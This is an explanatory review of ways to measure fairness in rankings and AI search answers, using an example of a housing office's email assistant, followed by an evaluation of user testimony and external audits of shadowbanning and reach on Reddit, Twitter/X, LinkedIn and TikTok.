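*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) rewrote the main measures in a common notation and tested them on real systems. One test used four algorithms that recommended books to 5,000 GoodReads users, with women authors as the protected group. The others used academic search engines that research teams had entered in TREC, a long-running series of evaluations. The measures gave no consistent answer about which systems were fairer, and pairs that gave similar results on one dataset often gave different results on another. An operator who can choose the measure after seeing the results may therefore be able to find one that makes its system look good.

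Some of the measures failed on ordinary data. The ratio of group A's exposure to group B's has no usable value when B gets no exposure, as happens when the screen shows only three emails. Many items also had no group label, which is likely in an inbox too, since an office rarely knows which of its correspondents are writing in a second language. For single rankings, Raj and Ekstrand recommend attention-weighted rank fairness, which compares each group's share of attention with a target that the auditor sets. In the sorted list, group A makes up half of the senders and gets 64 per cent of the attention.

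Schumacher and colleagues listed thirteen properties that someone might want in a measure of group fairness, such as giving more weight to changes near the top of a ranking. They checked eleven measures and found that most had only a few of these properties.

One of their proofs concerns two equally relevant items, one from each group, whose order is decided by a fair coin. This procedure is fair, so a good measure should give it a perfect score on average. The exposure ratio is 0.63 when one item is on top and 1.58 when the other is, which averages to 1.11, where 1 would be fair. An auditor who calculates a ratio for each ranking and then averages the ratios will therefore find bias in a system that has none, because a ratio can rise much further above 1 than it can fall below it. Subtracting one exposure from the other avoids this error, since +0.37 and −0.37 average to 0. Averaging each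 item's exposure over many rankings before dividing also avoids it.

Small groups are a more serious problem. Schumacher and colleagues simulated lists of 100 in which every member of one group ranked below every member of the other, and varied the size of the groups. Most measures gave a score closer to "fair" when the group at the bottom was a small minority than when it was the majority. The scores also changed with the length of the list, so it makes little sense to compare scores from a list of 20 and a list of 500. The one measure that avoided both problems counts how often a member of one group ranks above a member of the other. However, it gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, even though readers pay more attention to the top.

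Schumacher and colleagues also found that adding a constant to every relevance score can reverse the result of the proportional measures. Engineers often rescale scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For the six tenants, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Group A's mean is now four times group B's, and the proportional ratio drops from 1.75 to 0.45. By this measure, the list is now unfair to group A instead of group B, even though the six emails are in the same order. They advise against processing relevance scores before using them in these measures unless there is a good reason.

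### When the relevance score is biased

The rescaling problem is part of a larger one, which is that most of these measures treat the relevance scores as correct. Singh and Joachims assume that they know the true relevance of each item, but acknowledge that a real system would have to estimate it. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predictions, which they call the best ground truth available. In their job example, Singh and Joachims note that the women's scores might be slightly lower only because 3 per cent of employers are biased against women, but they don't address that problem.

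Suppose the assistant marks group B down for awkward phrasing, giving its members 0.46, 0.45 and 0.43 when fair scores would be 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. The order doesn't change, so neither does anyone's exposure. But the proportional ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.00, a perfect score, because the lower scores reduce the attention that group B appears to be owed.

*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) asks whether relevance can stand in for "worthiness", meaning how much attention an item deserves. Search engineers developed relevance scores to satisfy the person searching, and many systems infer them from clicks, so the scores reflect what searchers want. In hiring, one score may not serve both sides, because a job seeker gains from being seen by employers likely to hire her, while an employer gains from seeing people who are qualified and likely to stay.

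Balagopalan and her co-authors propose five tests for a relevance score:

- Credibility means that more deserving items get higher scores.
- Consistency means that the scores settle down as the system sees more data.
- Stability means that they don't change much when engineers retrain the same model.
- Comparability means that the ratios between scores match the ratios between true merits, which proportional exposure requires.
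- Availability means that every item has an unbiased score.

The researchers tried the tests on scores that a model had learned from simulated clicks, using two artificial datasets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. The scores passed on credibility, consistency and stability, but failed on comparability and availability in all three datasets. The correlation between learned and true relevance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, below the researchers' pass mark of 0.3. A score can therefore put items in roughly the right order, on average, and still be unfit for working out how much exposure each one should get.

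The effect on the final fairness figures was usually small. In one artificial dataset, the exposure ratio was 3.42 with true relevance and 3.41 with the learned scores. When the researchers made one group much larger than the other, the gap between the two figures grew in one of the datasets, and at some group sizes the system looked fairer than it was. But the simulated users clicked according to position and relevance, without favouring either group, so the experiment is little help in estimating how far off the figures would be if officers did avoid emails in clumsy English.

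Balagopalan and colleagues want anyone who uses relevance as a measure of merit to justify it in each setting, by first deciding what people there deserve attention for and then checking the relevance scores against that. They also suggest asking people directly to judge worthiness, correcting for the judges' known biases, and training models to give probabilities that match real frequencies. The housing office could have a repairs inspector grade a random sample of emails by hazard, without seeing the assistant's scores.

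Other approaches rely less on relevance. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum recommend giving everyone equal attention if there is reason to suspect bias and no confident way to correct it. Raj and Ekstrand suggest using equal-exposure measures as a warning sign, since a large gap between groups may point to unfair relevance data. In the example, an equal-exposure measure would still give 0.710 against 0.391 however badly the assistant had scored group B, but someone would have to read the emails to tell whether the gap was deserved.

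Singh and Joachims' 2019 method builds fairness into the training of the ranking model. In their tests, the model learned to avoid biased features of the data, which a program that only reorders finished scores cannot detect. The method would help if the assistant had learned to penalise spelling mistakes that the officers don't mind, but not if the officers who supplied the training judgements also penalised them, because the method uses those judgements as its definition of merit.

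### When the reader gets one answer

Position weights assume that someone reads down a list. If the officer asks her assistant which repairs are outstanding and gets a paragraph citing two emails, there is no line 34 to weight. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer.

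A source can drop out at many points before the reader sees an answer. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) lists the steps in a commercial AI search engine. The engine may decide whether to search at all, rewrite the question as several searches, collect candidate pages, reorder them and cut the list, fit some of the text into the model's input, write the answer, and attach citations. A page can influence the answer without being cited.

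Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, argue that position weights don't carry over, because the model processes every document it receives. They therefore give each of these documents an exposure of 1. This is a simplification, since the order of the input can also affect the model's output. By this measure, an assistant that passes all six tenants' emails to the model gives them equal exposure, even if the answer mentions only A1. The paper therefore also measures each document's utility and attribution. Utility is how much the model's answer improves when it has that document, compared with having none. Attribution is whether another model judges that the finished answer follows from the document.

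The test used 548 queries built from Wikipedia articles, ten retrieved documents per query, and two small open models. Adding retrieval made the answers more accurate overall but widened the accuracy gaps between groups of queries. The groups were based on distinctions such as popular and obscure subjects, so the result concerns what readers can find out about a subject, not how the system treats the people who write.

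Much of the damage may happen during retrieval. In the experiments in *Towards FairRAG* (2026), the balance between demographic groups in the generated text closely followed their balance in the retrieved documents, on average across several ranking methods. This suggests that the older exposure measures are still useful when applied to the list of documents the model reads, but they can only compare items on that list. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes "blind spots", which are people, places or things that a retrieval system tends to miss whatever the user asks. If the search never finds a tenant's email, rotating the order of the retrieved emails doesn't help that tenant.

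Researchers can treat the citations in AI search answers as the scarce places in a ranking. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (2026) did this for content creators in Web3 (blockchain-based online services) and found that AI search engines favoured the ten leading creators more than chance would explain. It assumes that every citation gets the same attention and has no data on clicks, so it estimates the exposure a creator could get. It also found that a search engine's answers differ between its ordinary interface and its programming interface (API), so an audit through the API may not describe what the public sees.

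AI search engines can list a source without using it in the answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that 66 per cent of the sources listed by Chinese-language AI search engines contributed to the body of the answer, 30 per cent had a substantial role in it, and 8 per cent had a deep one. An auditor who gave every listed source the same exposure would therefore count about a third of them as heard when none of their content reached the text. The sources that are used also get unequal shares of the answer, and in *Answer Bubbles* (2026) the longest sources were the most over-represented.

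An auditor can combine Wojtowicz and his co-authors' all-or-nothing weights for AI-written text with expected exposure by asking the same question many times and counting how often each sender appears. If the assistant retrieves B1's email in 80 per cent of runs and mentions it in 10 per cent of those, B1 appears in 8 per cent of answers. To raise that figure, the office needs to know how often the email is left out at each step. Anyone who can question the assistant can count the mentions, but seeing what it retrieved requires access to its logs.

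## What users report and test for themselves

People who post on social media can usually see how many others viewed each post, so they may at least notice when fewer people see them. Users who suspect that a platform is hiding them compare this week's view counts with last week's, ask friends whether a post appears, or change something about their account and post again.

### How many people believe it

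Gabriel Nicholas ran the best-known survey on shadowbanning for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights non-profit. Thakur, CDT's research director, reported in the 2022 announcement *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them. Men, Republicans, Hispanic people and people who are not cisgender were more likely than others to believe this. Users who thought they had been shadowbanned most often blamed their political views (39 per cent) or their positions on social issues (29 per cent).

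MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 9.2 per cent of users suspected this had happened to them in the past year, and The Conversation gives the sample as 1,006 people. Rekdal's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* describes a sample of 1,205 that included 274 people who believed they had been shadowbanned (23 per cent). CDT (2022) set a quota of 300 such people in its questionnaire, presumably to have enough of them to question in detail, so the 23 per cent is not an estimate of how common the belief is.

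The questionnaire described a shadowban as a platform "blocking" a profile or post from public view or from other people's feeds while everything looks normal to the user, which is close to the word's old meaning. Someone who thought a platform was showing their posts to half as many people might have answered no, so the survey may understate how many people suspect demotion. But it also counted people who only "had a feeling" as well as those who said they knew.

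CDT asked people who believed they had been shadowbanned what first made them suspect it, and let them choose up to two answers. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) reports that 44 per cent chose a drop in engagement, such as fewer likes and comments, and 42 per cent had looked for their own posts from a second account. Checking from a second account gives better evidence. Likes can fall because a post is dull or followers are on holiday, but if a post is missing from a hashtag page when viewed from another account, something has left it out. The check works less well on a personalised feed, where a post may be missing only because the platform expected that viewer to ignore it.

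### How often the suspicion is right

On Reddit, researchers can compare users' suspicions that they have been shadowbanned with whether they actually were. When users post in the forum r/ShadowBan, a bot tells them whether Reddit has shadowbanned their account and which of their recent posts are missing. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) covers the forum's first decade, from 2011, and reports 94,173 checks by 52,539 users. In 3.4 per cent of those checks, Reddit had shadowbanned the account.

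Suchow and his co-authors also surveyed 500 users who had checked in 2021. The largest group, 16 per cent, had noticed less engagement than they expected. Another 10.6 per cent had seen a post removed, and 5.5 per cent thought they had written something controversial. In this survey, 2.7 per cent had found that their profile was invisible to a friend or in a private browser window, far fewer than the 42 per cent in the CDT survey. Part of the gap may be because CDT offered people a list of answers to tick, while the Reddit researchers asked them to explain.

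The 96.6 per cent figure probably overstates how often users were mistaken. Some may have posted in the forum out of curiosity. Reddit can also remove a single post without telling its author, so a user who wrongly suspects a shadowban may still be right that a post disappeared. The count also leaves out people who never suspect anything, like the Reddit user who spent a year commenting to nobody, so it can't show how many shadowbanned people notice.

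Researchers at the University of Michigan surveyed and interviewed people of different races, genders and sexual orientations. They found that users test one another's suspicions and share the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". According to the TikTok audit, interview studies find that users treat a gap in views between two comparable posts as definitive proof. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who studied marginalised creators, point out that shadowbanning is less risky for a platform than removing content because shadowbanning is hard to detect or confirm.

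### Denials that users cannot check

In 2020 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that "Shadowbanning is not a thing." Cotter's article *Shadowbanning is not a thing* takes its title from that remark and draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on their posts, blogs and videos. Cotter uses the term "black box gaslighting" for the way platforms make users doubt what they have seen for themselves. Users assume that a company understands its own algorithm better than they do, and they have no way to check who is right. When the company denies what they have noticed, they lose confidence in their own observations, and other people take their criticism less seriously.

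The idea was already circulating among users. *Posting Into the Void*, a 2020 survey report by the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling (described in Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real*), had used the term "platform gaslighting". People in the CDT research also often said that companies' public denials made them feel gaslit.

A denial can have this effect without being false. On a help page quoted by Rekdal, Twitter wrote "we don't shadow ban! Ever" and linked to a post explaining that it ranked "bad-faith actors" lower. In 2022 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook had no shadowbanning policy, but acknowledged that people who used the word were probably talking about its demotions. A user whose posts Facebook had demoted would have been right about the drop in views, but would still have heard that shadowbanning didn't exist.

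"Gaslighting" also suggests an intention to mislead, which interviews with 17 influencers can't establish. Judging by the Reddit figures, a company that tells a user "we haven't shadowbanned you" will often be telling the truth, but the user can't tell an honest denial from a dishonest one. Reddit users can check by asking the bot. In October 2021, Instagram introduced a partial equivalent, Account Status, which shows professional accounts whether Instagram can recommend their posts to people who don't follow them, but not how highly it ranks those posts.

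### The LinkedIn experiments

The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (2025) describes how Cindy Gallop, an entrepreneur with more than 140,000 LinkedIn followers, found in 2025 that her impressions, the number of times the site displayed her posts, "fell off a cliff". That August, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering, Tim Jurka, wrote that the company had recently added large language models to the systems that classify and distribute posts.

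Over the summer, Gallop and another founder, Jane Evans, asked two men, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, to post the same content as them at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, according to Rosseinsky in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*. Gallop's post reached about 800 people, or roughly 0.6 per cent of her followers. Each man got several thousand impressions, and one reached more people than he had followers. Gallop took the results to LinkedIn, whose investigation produced no result, according to TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

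In November other women began switching their profiles to male, many of them under the hashtag #WearThePants. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, and the other three articles reported these results, among others:

| User | What the user changed | What the user reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, and the wording of her profile and posts | Impressions quadrupled within a week | The Washington Post |
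| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over three months | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting | A repost got 30,717 impressions; the original got fewer than 150 | The Washington Post |
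| Rachel Fairley | Gender, pronouns and name | Traffic up within two hours | TechFinitive |
| Frank Dias | Gender setting, to female | Engagement fell | TechFinitive |
| Cass Cooper, who is Black | Profile, to that of a white man and then a Black man | Reach fell, and fell further as a Black man | The Washington Post |

The Washington Post also looked through hundreds of posts and comments on LinkedIn and found men and women who had switched and seen no meaningful change.

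LinkedIn replied on 20 November in a post by Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI. According to Social Media Today, which quotes the post, Jain said LinkedIn doesn't use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post. She said its teams had tested "a number of these posts and comparisons" and concluded that the author's gender, pronouns and other demographic details didn't affect how widely the site distributed them. She said the ranking does use a member's industry, position, network and activity. She also said that more people were posting and competing for attention, and that a side-by-side comparison of two posts doesn't prove bias. A spokesperson added that changing the gender on a profile doesn't affect how its content appears.

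### Other explanations for the jumps

Several of the women changed more than the gender on their profiles. Cornish also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile and some old posts in a more "male-coded" style, so we can't tell from her result whether gender or wording was responsible. When she described the experiment in her own voice, that post got fewer impressions than she had become used to. Readers can also see a new name or photograph and may respond differently to a man, and their responses then affect the ranking.

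Novelty is another problem. Fairley made her switch on International Men's Day and posted about it, and 55 people reposted her. Her critics attributed the jump to the topic. She answered that people had to see the post before they could share it, and that her older posts were doing better too. But visitors who came for the new post could have also read the old ones.

Views also vary a great deal from post to post, and people are most likely to try something new after a bad spell. Suppose that nine in ten of a user's posts get 100 views and one in ten, at random, gets 1,000. If 1,000 such users change their gender setting after an ordinary post and then post once more, about 100 of them will see a rise of 900 per cent, even if the setting does nothing. Those 100 have a large increase to report, unlike most of the others. LinkedIn's feed then affects which of these reports spread, and so influences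 some of the evidence people see about the feed itself.

To measure these swings, the women would need a control group of similar users, chosen at random, who kept their profiles as they were and posted at the same times. Without one, Ayling can't tell how much her impressions would have grown over those three months anyway. She said her test was "in no way scientific".

Gallop and Evans's test was better designed because the accounts posted the same content at the same time. But it involved only four accounts, which differed in their networks, their past activity and how often their followers log in. If chance alone decided the accounts' order, both men would finish ahead of both women one time in six. The women's much larger following makes the result more surprising than that, but a large following may include many people who rarely visit the site.

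### What LinkedIn's reply leaves open

A ranking system can disadvantage women without using gender if it relies on something that differs between men and women. Suppose a feed gives posts about finance 1,000 views each and posts about care work 500. Of 100 people who post about finance, 70 are men, and of 100 who post about care work, 70 are women. If each person posts once, the men average 850 views and the women 650, even though the feed treats men and women within each field identically. Hinchliffe similarly argues that if LinkedIn's feed uses position and network as signals, it will pass on advantages that men already have in business.

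Wording could have the same effect. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, describes a LinkedIn model that picks posts from people a member doesn't follow. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers in which a language model encodes the meaning of a text. Those numbers could reflect someone's gender through their job or phrasing, even if nobody enters it. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) matched posts on Twitter/X to survey respondents and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

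Proxies can't explain every result in the table. Taylor and Ayling say they changed only the setting, not their job, network or way of writing. If LinkedIn disadvantages women only through those proxies, changing the setting should have had no effect. Their jumps therefore either contradict LinkedIn's statement or have another cause, such as chance. Cornish's rewording is flawed as an experiment, but it comes closer to testing proxies.

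Jain's account of LinkedIn's own tests is also hard to assess. It mentions "a number of these posts" but gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error. If engineers change the gender on a profile and rerun the ranking, they will find no difference as long as gender isn't an input, even if the system strongly favours male-coded language. To detect proxies, they would have to compare the reach of men's and women's posts and decide which differences between the posts justify a gap. LinkedIn says it checks whether its systems rank one group systematically lower than another. A company needs to know members' gender to look for a gender gap, though Social Media Today thought it odd for LinkedIn to mention the check, since it shows that LinkedIn tracks gender. TechCrunch's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* reports that LinkedIn uses demographic data only for such tests.

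Saint-Jacques, a LinkedIn researcher, had earlier told Fortune (2020) that equal treatment can still lead to unequal outcomes, which is why leaving gender out isn't enough. At the time, the company was checking even changes of background colour for unequal effects. Quiñonero-Candela, Wu, Jain and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that definitions of fairness can be incompatible, so a finding of "no bias" depends on which definition the testers used.

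### Follow-up in 2026

Outsiders do not appear to have published a controlled test of gender in LinkedIn's feed. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) is an independent audit for gender and race bias, but it covers the search tool that recruiters use. The feed of 2025 also no longer exists. In March 2026 LinkedIn described a rebuilt system that ranks posts with language models, according to PPC Land. LinkedIn said the new system "better understands what a post is actually about", Social Media Today reported, so phrasing may matter more than before.

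The closest large-scale equivalent of Gallop and Evans's test comes from Bluesky, a smaller social network. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text on the same feeds. Authors new to a feed tended to rank below those with a history there, by an estimated 0.061 on a scale where first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. So an account's past can affect how much exposure the same words get. This doesn't explain the LinkedIn result, since Gallop had used the site for 20 years, but it shows why two pairs of accounts are too few to isolate the effect of gender.

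### Testimony as a source of leads

User reports are most useful for showing researchers where to look. Cooper's results suggest testing race and gender together, because a study that only compared men with women would miss their combined effect. Taylor's and Ayling's results suggest changing only the gender setting on a large random sample of accounts. Nicholas's essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* cites Carolina Are, an academic and pole-dancing instructor who documented how Instagram kept pole-dancing posts off its hashtag and Explore pages. She named the pages and the kind of post, so others could check.

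User reports can't show how common the problem is. The CDT survey measured how many people believe they have been shadowbanned, and the Reddit study covered only people who went to a particular forum. The women who posted about LinkedIn were self-selected. To estimate a rate, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on who noticed or complained, which statistical audits of reach can provide.

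Complaints also come mostly from people who can see how many views their messages get. A LinkedIn user gets a view count for every post and can compare it with a friend's. The tenant with the mouldy bedroom sent an email, which has no view count, and doesn't know the other tenants who wrote that week.

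## Measuring reach and citations from outside

Researchers can avoid depending on who complains by choosing the accounts themselves and testing all of them. Some check whether an account is missing from places where it should appear, such as search results. Others compare how many views different people's posts get. A missing account is easy to confirm, but checking for one doesn't detect a post that reached half as many people as usual. View counts show a partial loss like this, but not what caused it.

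### Testing whether Twitter hid an account

When Twitter denied shadowbanning anyone in July 2018, it acknowledged some visibility problems and put them down to bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested that explanation. In April 2020 their software visited more than 2.5 million profiles and looked for three kinds of ban:

- Under a suggestion ban, Twitter never suggests the account to people who are searching for or mentioning someone.
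- Under a search ban, the account doesn't appear in search results even when someone types its exact name.
- Under a ghost ban, other people see a notice that the tweet is unavailable where the account's tweet should be.

They counted an account as shadowbanned if any of the three applied. Anyone could confirm a positive result by looking, so false alarms should be rare. But Twitter may also have reduced visibility in ways outsiders couldn't test for, in which case the real number was higher.

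The researchers started from four groups: random users, celebrities, French members of parliament, and accounts that a tracking site listed as "trollbots". They also tested the people these users had interacted with, and those people's contacts. Twitter had banned 2.34 per cent of the profiles around the random users, 1.97 per cent around the trollbots, 0.74 per cent around the celebrities and 0.50 per cent around the politicians.

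The bans came in clusters, whereas a bug that struck users at random would have scattered them evenly. In one random user's network of 703 profiles, the software found 319 banned, when the average rate would predict about 16. The probability of that by chance is about 1 in 10³¹⁵. Across the random sample, the contacts of a banned user had a 9.3 per cent chance of being banned too, nearly four times the average. A model in which bans spread between contacts like an infection fitted the data much better than a model of random bans. Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that the random bug was "statistically unlikely".

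Le Merrer and his co-authors found tens of thousands of hidden accounts on Twitter and rejected the company's explanation for them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, a 2026 paper by Ibrahim and Girmay, misreports them as arguing that much of the public evidence for shadowbanning doesn't hold up under careful measurement.

But they rejected only one kind of bug. A faulty spam filter that reacted to a particular phrase, language or app would also produce clumps, because people who talk to each other tend to share these. A deliberate rule against spam would too. The infection model describes where the bans were, and a single visit to each profile can't show whether one user's ban led to another's.

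In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) tested the accounts of about 25,000 American users several times in 2020 and 2021 and found that shadowbans were relatively rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified or older accounts were less likely. *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, a later poster on the project by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, reports that the team drew 30 users from each of 1,607 US counties to cover a range of places. They found these users through location-tagged tweets, which many people never post.

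An earlier version, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes's *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), reports that 6.2 per cent of 41,092 accounts had been shadowbanned at least once in six rounds of testing. This is compatible with the French team's 2.34 per cent, because Jaidka's team tested many accounts more than once and also counted a fourth restriction, in which Twitter puts someone's replies behind a "Show more replies" button. This is closer to demotion than to a ban, since a determined reader can still find the replies.

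Accounts that tweeted about politics, on the left or the right, were more likely to have their replies hidden, as were accounts that used offensive language. According to the poster, hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021, so a researcher who tested only in the summer of 2020 could have reported a lasting bias that was gone a year later. The finding on offensive language is even less certain. The 2021 version names incivility as a predictor of shadowbans, but in its own table uncivil accounts had fewer search bans and ghost bans than others, and not clearly more hidden replies.

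The sample also lost many accounts because Twitter suspended them or their owners deleted them before a test. If Twitter tended to hide accounts shortly before suspending them, the audit would have missed some of the people Twitter treated most harshly.

### Counting views on X

Twitter, now X, began publishing view counts in 2022, which gave outsiders a way to look for partial losses of reach. In *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues divided each tweet's views by its author's follower count. They used two existing collections. Excluding replies, retweets and quotes, these contained 1.8 million tweets about military aid to Ukraine in the winter of 2022–23 and 7.2 million about the 2024 US election.

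Links made the biggest difference. In the Ukraine collection, the median tweet without a link got 0.246 views per follower, while the median tweet linking to a news outlet got 0.033. In the election collection, the figures were 0.056 and 0.012. Galeazzi and his co-authors put the gap at roughly eightfold for Ukraine and fourfold for the election, and conclude that X's algorithm systematically penalises links.

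X may well have had such a rule, but view counts can't establish it. If people who follow a link leave the site before reacting, a feed that ranks posts by predicted likes and replies would rank links low without a rule against them. People who post links also differ from people who don't. One heavily represented account in the election data posted 38 tweets a day, 97.5 per cent of them with links to other sites. Comparing each author's tweets with and without links would have removed that difference.

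Viewpoint mattered much less. The median Trump supporter got 0.049 views per follower and the median opponent 0.048. On Ukraine, supporters of military aid got 0.118 and opponents 0.136. Galeazzi and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an account's visibility and that of the accounts that interacted with it, although Le Merrer's team had found that bans were clustered. Both results can be right, since they concern different years and kinds of restriction.

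Views per follower differed widely between some individual accounts. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, got 0.084 views per follower and the Russian state outlet RT got 0.007, although people who saw their tweets were about equally likely to retweet them. Galeazzi and his co-authors think this is strong evidence that X reduced RT's visibility. Donald Trump got 0.132 views per follower and Kamala Harris got 0.030, although people who saw Harris's tweets retweeted them more often.

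Followers can be inactive or fake, so two accounts with the same number of followers may have very different audiences. The statistical test compared 553 tweets from the Kyiv Independent with 258 from RT, and it shows convincingly that these two accounts got different numbers of views. It can't show whether X treats Russian outlets worse than Ukrainian ones, because it covers only one of each, and collecting more tweets from the same two accounts wouldn't change that.

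### One TikTok dataset, two answers

Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok audit shows how large this problem can become, because its result depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation. They chose 67 accounts that took sides on American immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. Each account had between 2,500 and 22 million followers. From 3 to 28 April 2026 they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings. A vote among three language models identified 940 of the videos as being about one of the three topics. The researchers then compared views per 1,000 followers on each side.

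They first pooled the data, as they say earlier studies had done, treating every hourly reading as a separate observation. They then calculated p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the side an account took made no difference, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. The p-value was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for Israel and Palestine, and for Trump it was too small for the software to represent. In this analysis, TikTok appeared to be suppressing pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump accounts.

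They then took the highest view count recorded for each video, adjusted it for followers, and calculated each account's median. They compared the sides using Cliff's delta (δ), which pairs every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairings in which the first side's account has the higher median minus the share in which it has the lower one, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no difference. δ was 0.08 for Trump, 0.06 for Israel and Palestine and 0.07 for immigration, with p-values between 0.71 and 0.93. A δ of 0.06 means that the pro-Israel account had the higher median in about 53 pairings out of 100.

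The same data can give both answers, depending on whether a test treats repeated measurements as independent. Someone who wants to know whether men are taller than women could measure two men and two women every hour for a hundred hours. That would give 400 measurements but only four people, too few to rule out chance. A test that treats the measurements as coming from 400 different people would report overwhelming evidence. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. The TikTok readings have the same problem, because a video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock.

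The design effect measures how much the repetition inflates a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of readings per video. The intraclass correlation, ρ, describes how alike the readings of one video are. If it is 0, they are no more alike than readings of different videos, the design effect is 1, and every reading counts in full. If it is 1, they are identical, and all the readings of a video count as one. The 940 videos had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and ρ was 0.98:

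1 + (184 − 1) × 0.98 ≈ 180

Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives about 960 independent observations, so a month of hourly readings contained hardly more information about reach than one reading per video.

Even 960 is too many, because videos from the same account also resemble each other. The comparison for Israel and Palestine used 406 videos from 25 accounts, or about 16 per account. If the correlation within accounts were 0.5, an illustrative figure, the design effect would be 8.6 and the 406 videos would count as about 47 independent ones.

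Ibrahim and Girmay also measured how often each method raises a false alarm. They randomly shuffled the side labels among the accounts 3,000 times, leaving everything else unchanged. In this constructed null, the labels mean nothing, so any difference between the "sides" is due to chance. A sound test should report a significant difference in about 5 per cent of the shuffles. The account-level test did so in 4 per cent, but the pooled test did so in 95 per cent, which means it would almost always find "suppression" between two randomly chosen groups of accounts.

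Published claims about TikTok have relied on similar comparisons. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a peer-reviewed study of 318 videos about the fighting in May 2021, which treated each video as independent. They also cite a Network Contagion Research Institute report that compared hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram with no measure of uncertainty. Comparisons of that kind were used in testimony before the US Congress.

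Pooling shrank the p-values and also changed the effect size, though Ibrahim and Girmay put less emphasis on the second change. They describe the effect as small whatever the unit, but for Trump, δ rose from 0.08 when they compared accounts to 0.40 when they compared videos. The accounts had each posted from 1 to 164 relevant videos, so comparing videos gives most weight to the busiest accounts. The result describes what happened to a typical video, which may be quite different from what happened to a typical account.

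### Account size, video age and language

On Israel and Palestine, Ibrahim and Girmay also found three confounds, differences between the two sides that had nothing to do with their opinions but could produce a gap in reach by themselves.

The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers. On this topic, accounts with more followers hardly got more views, since TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the author. If two accounts get the same number of views and one has 3.6 times as many followers, the larger one gets 72 per cent fewer views per follower and will look suppressed only because of its size. The study of X also divided views by followers, so its comparisons between accounts of different sizes have the same weakness.

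The videos also differed in age. When the hourly readings began, the median pro-Israel video had been online for 128 hours and the median pro-Palestinian video for less than one hour. Many readings therefore compared videos that had been collecting views for days with videos that had just been posted.

Language is the hardest factor to account for. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic, and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did. If TikTok had shown Arabic videos to fewer people, the pro-Palestinian side would have lost reach, and no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of language from the effect of opinion. Ibrahim and Girmay repeated the comparison with only the English videos. The estimate changed sign (δ = −0.21) but was compatible with no difference (p = 0.42). This result doesn't show how TikTok treats Arabic, and a penalty on the language would harm someone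 who posts in Arabic as much as a penalty on their politics.

### What the TikTok result leaves open

A study that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. This table shows the account-level results with their 95 per cent confidence intervals. A positive δ means the first side named was ahead.

| Topic | Accounts | Views per follower, δ | Reactions per view, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
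| Trump | 17 for, 14 against | 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.49) | −0.51 (−0.82 to −0.15) |
| Israel and Palestine | 13 pro-Israel, 12 pro-Palestinian | 0.06 (−0.41 to 0.51) | −0.64 (−0.94 to −0.26) |
| Immigration enforcement | 6 for, 5 against | 0.07 (−0.67 to 0.73) | −0.13 (−0.80 to 0.60) |

The immigration sample is too small to support any conclusion. For the other two topics, the audit rules out gaps in reach larger than about 0.5, but its intervals still include a δ of 0.4, at which the favoured side would win 70 pairings out of 100. The test would also miss a true gap of 0.5 about one time in three.

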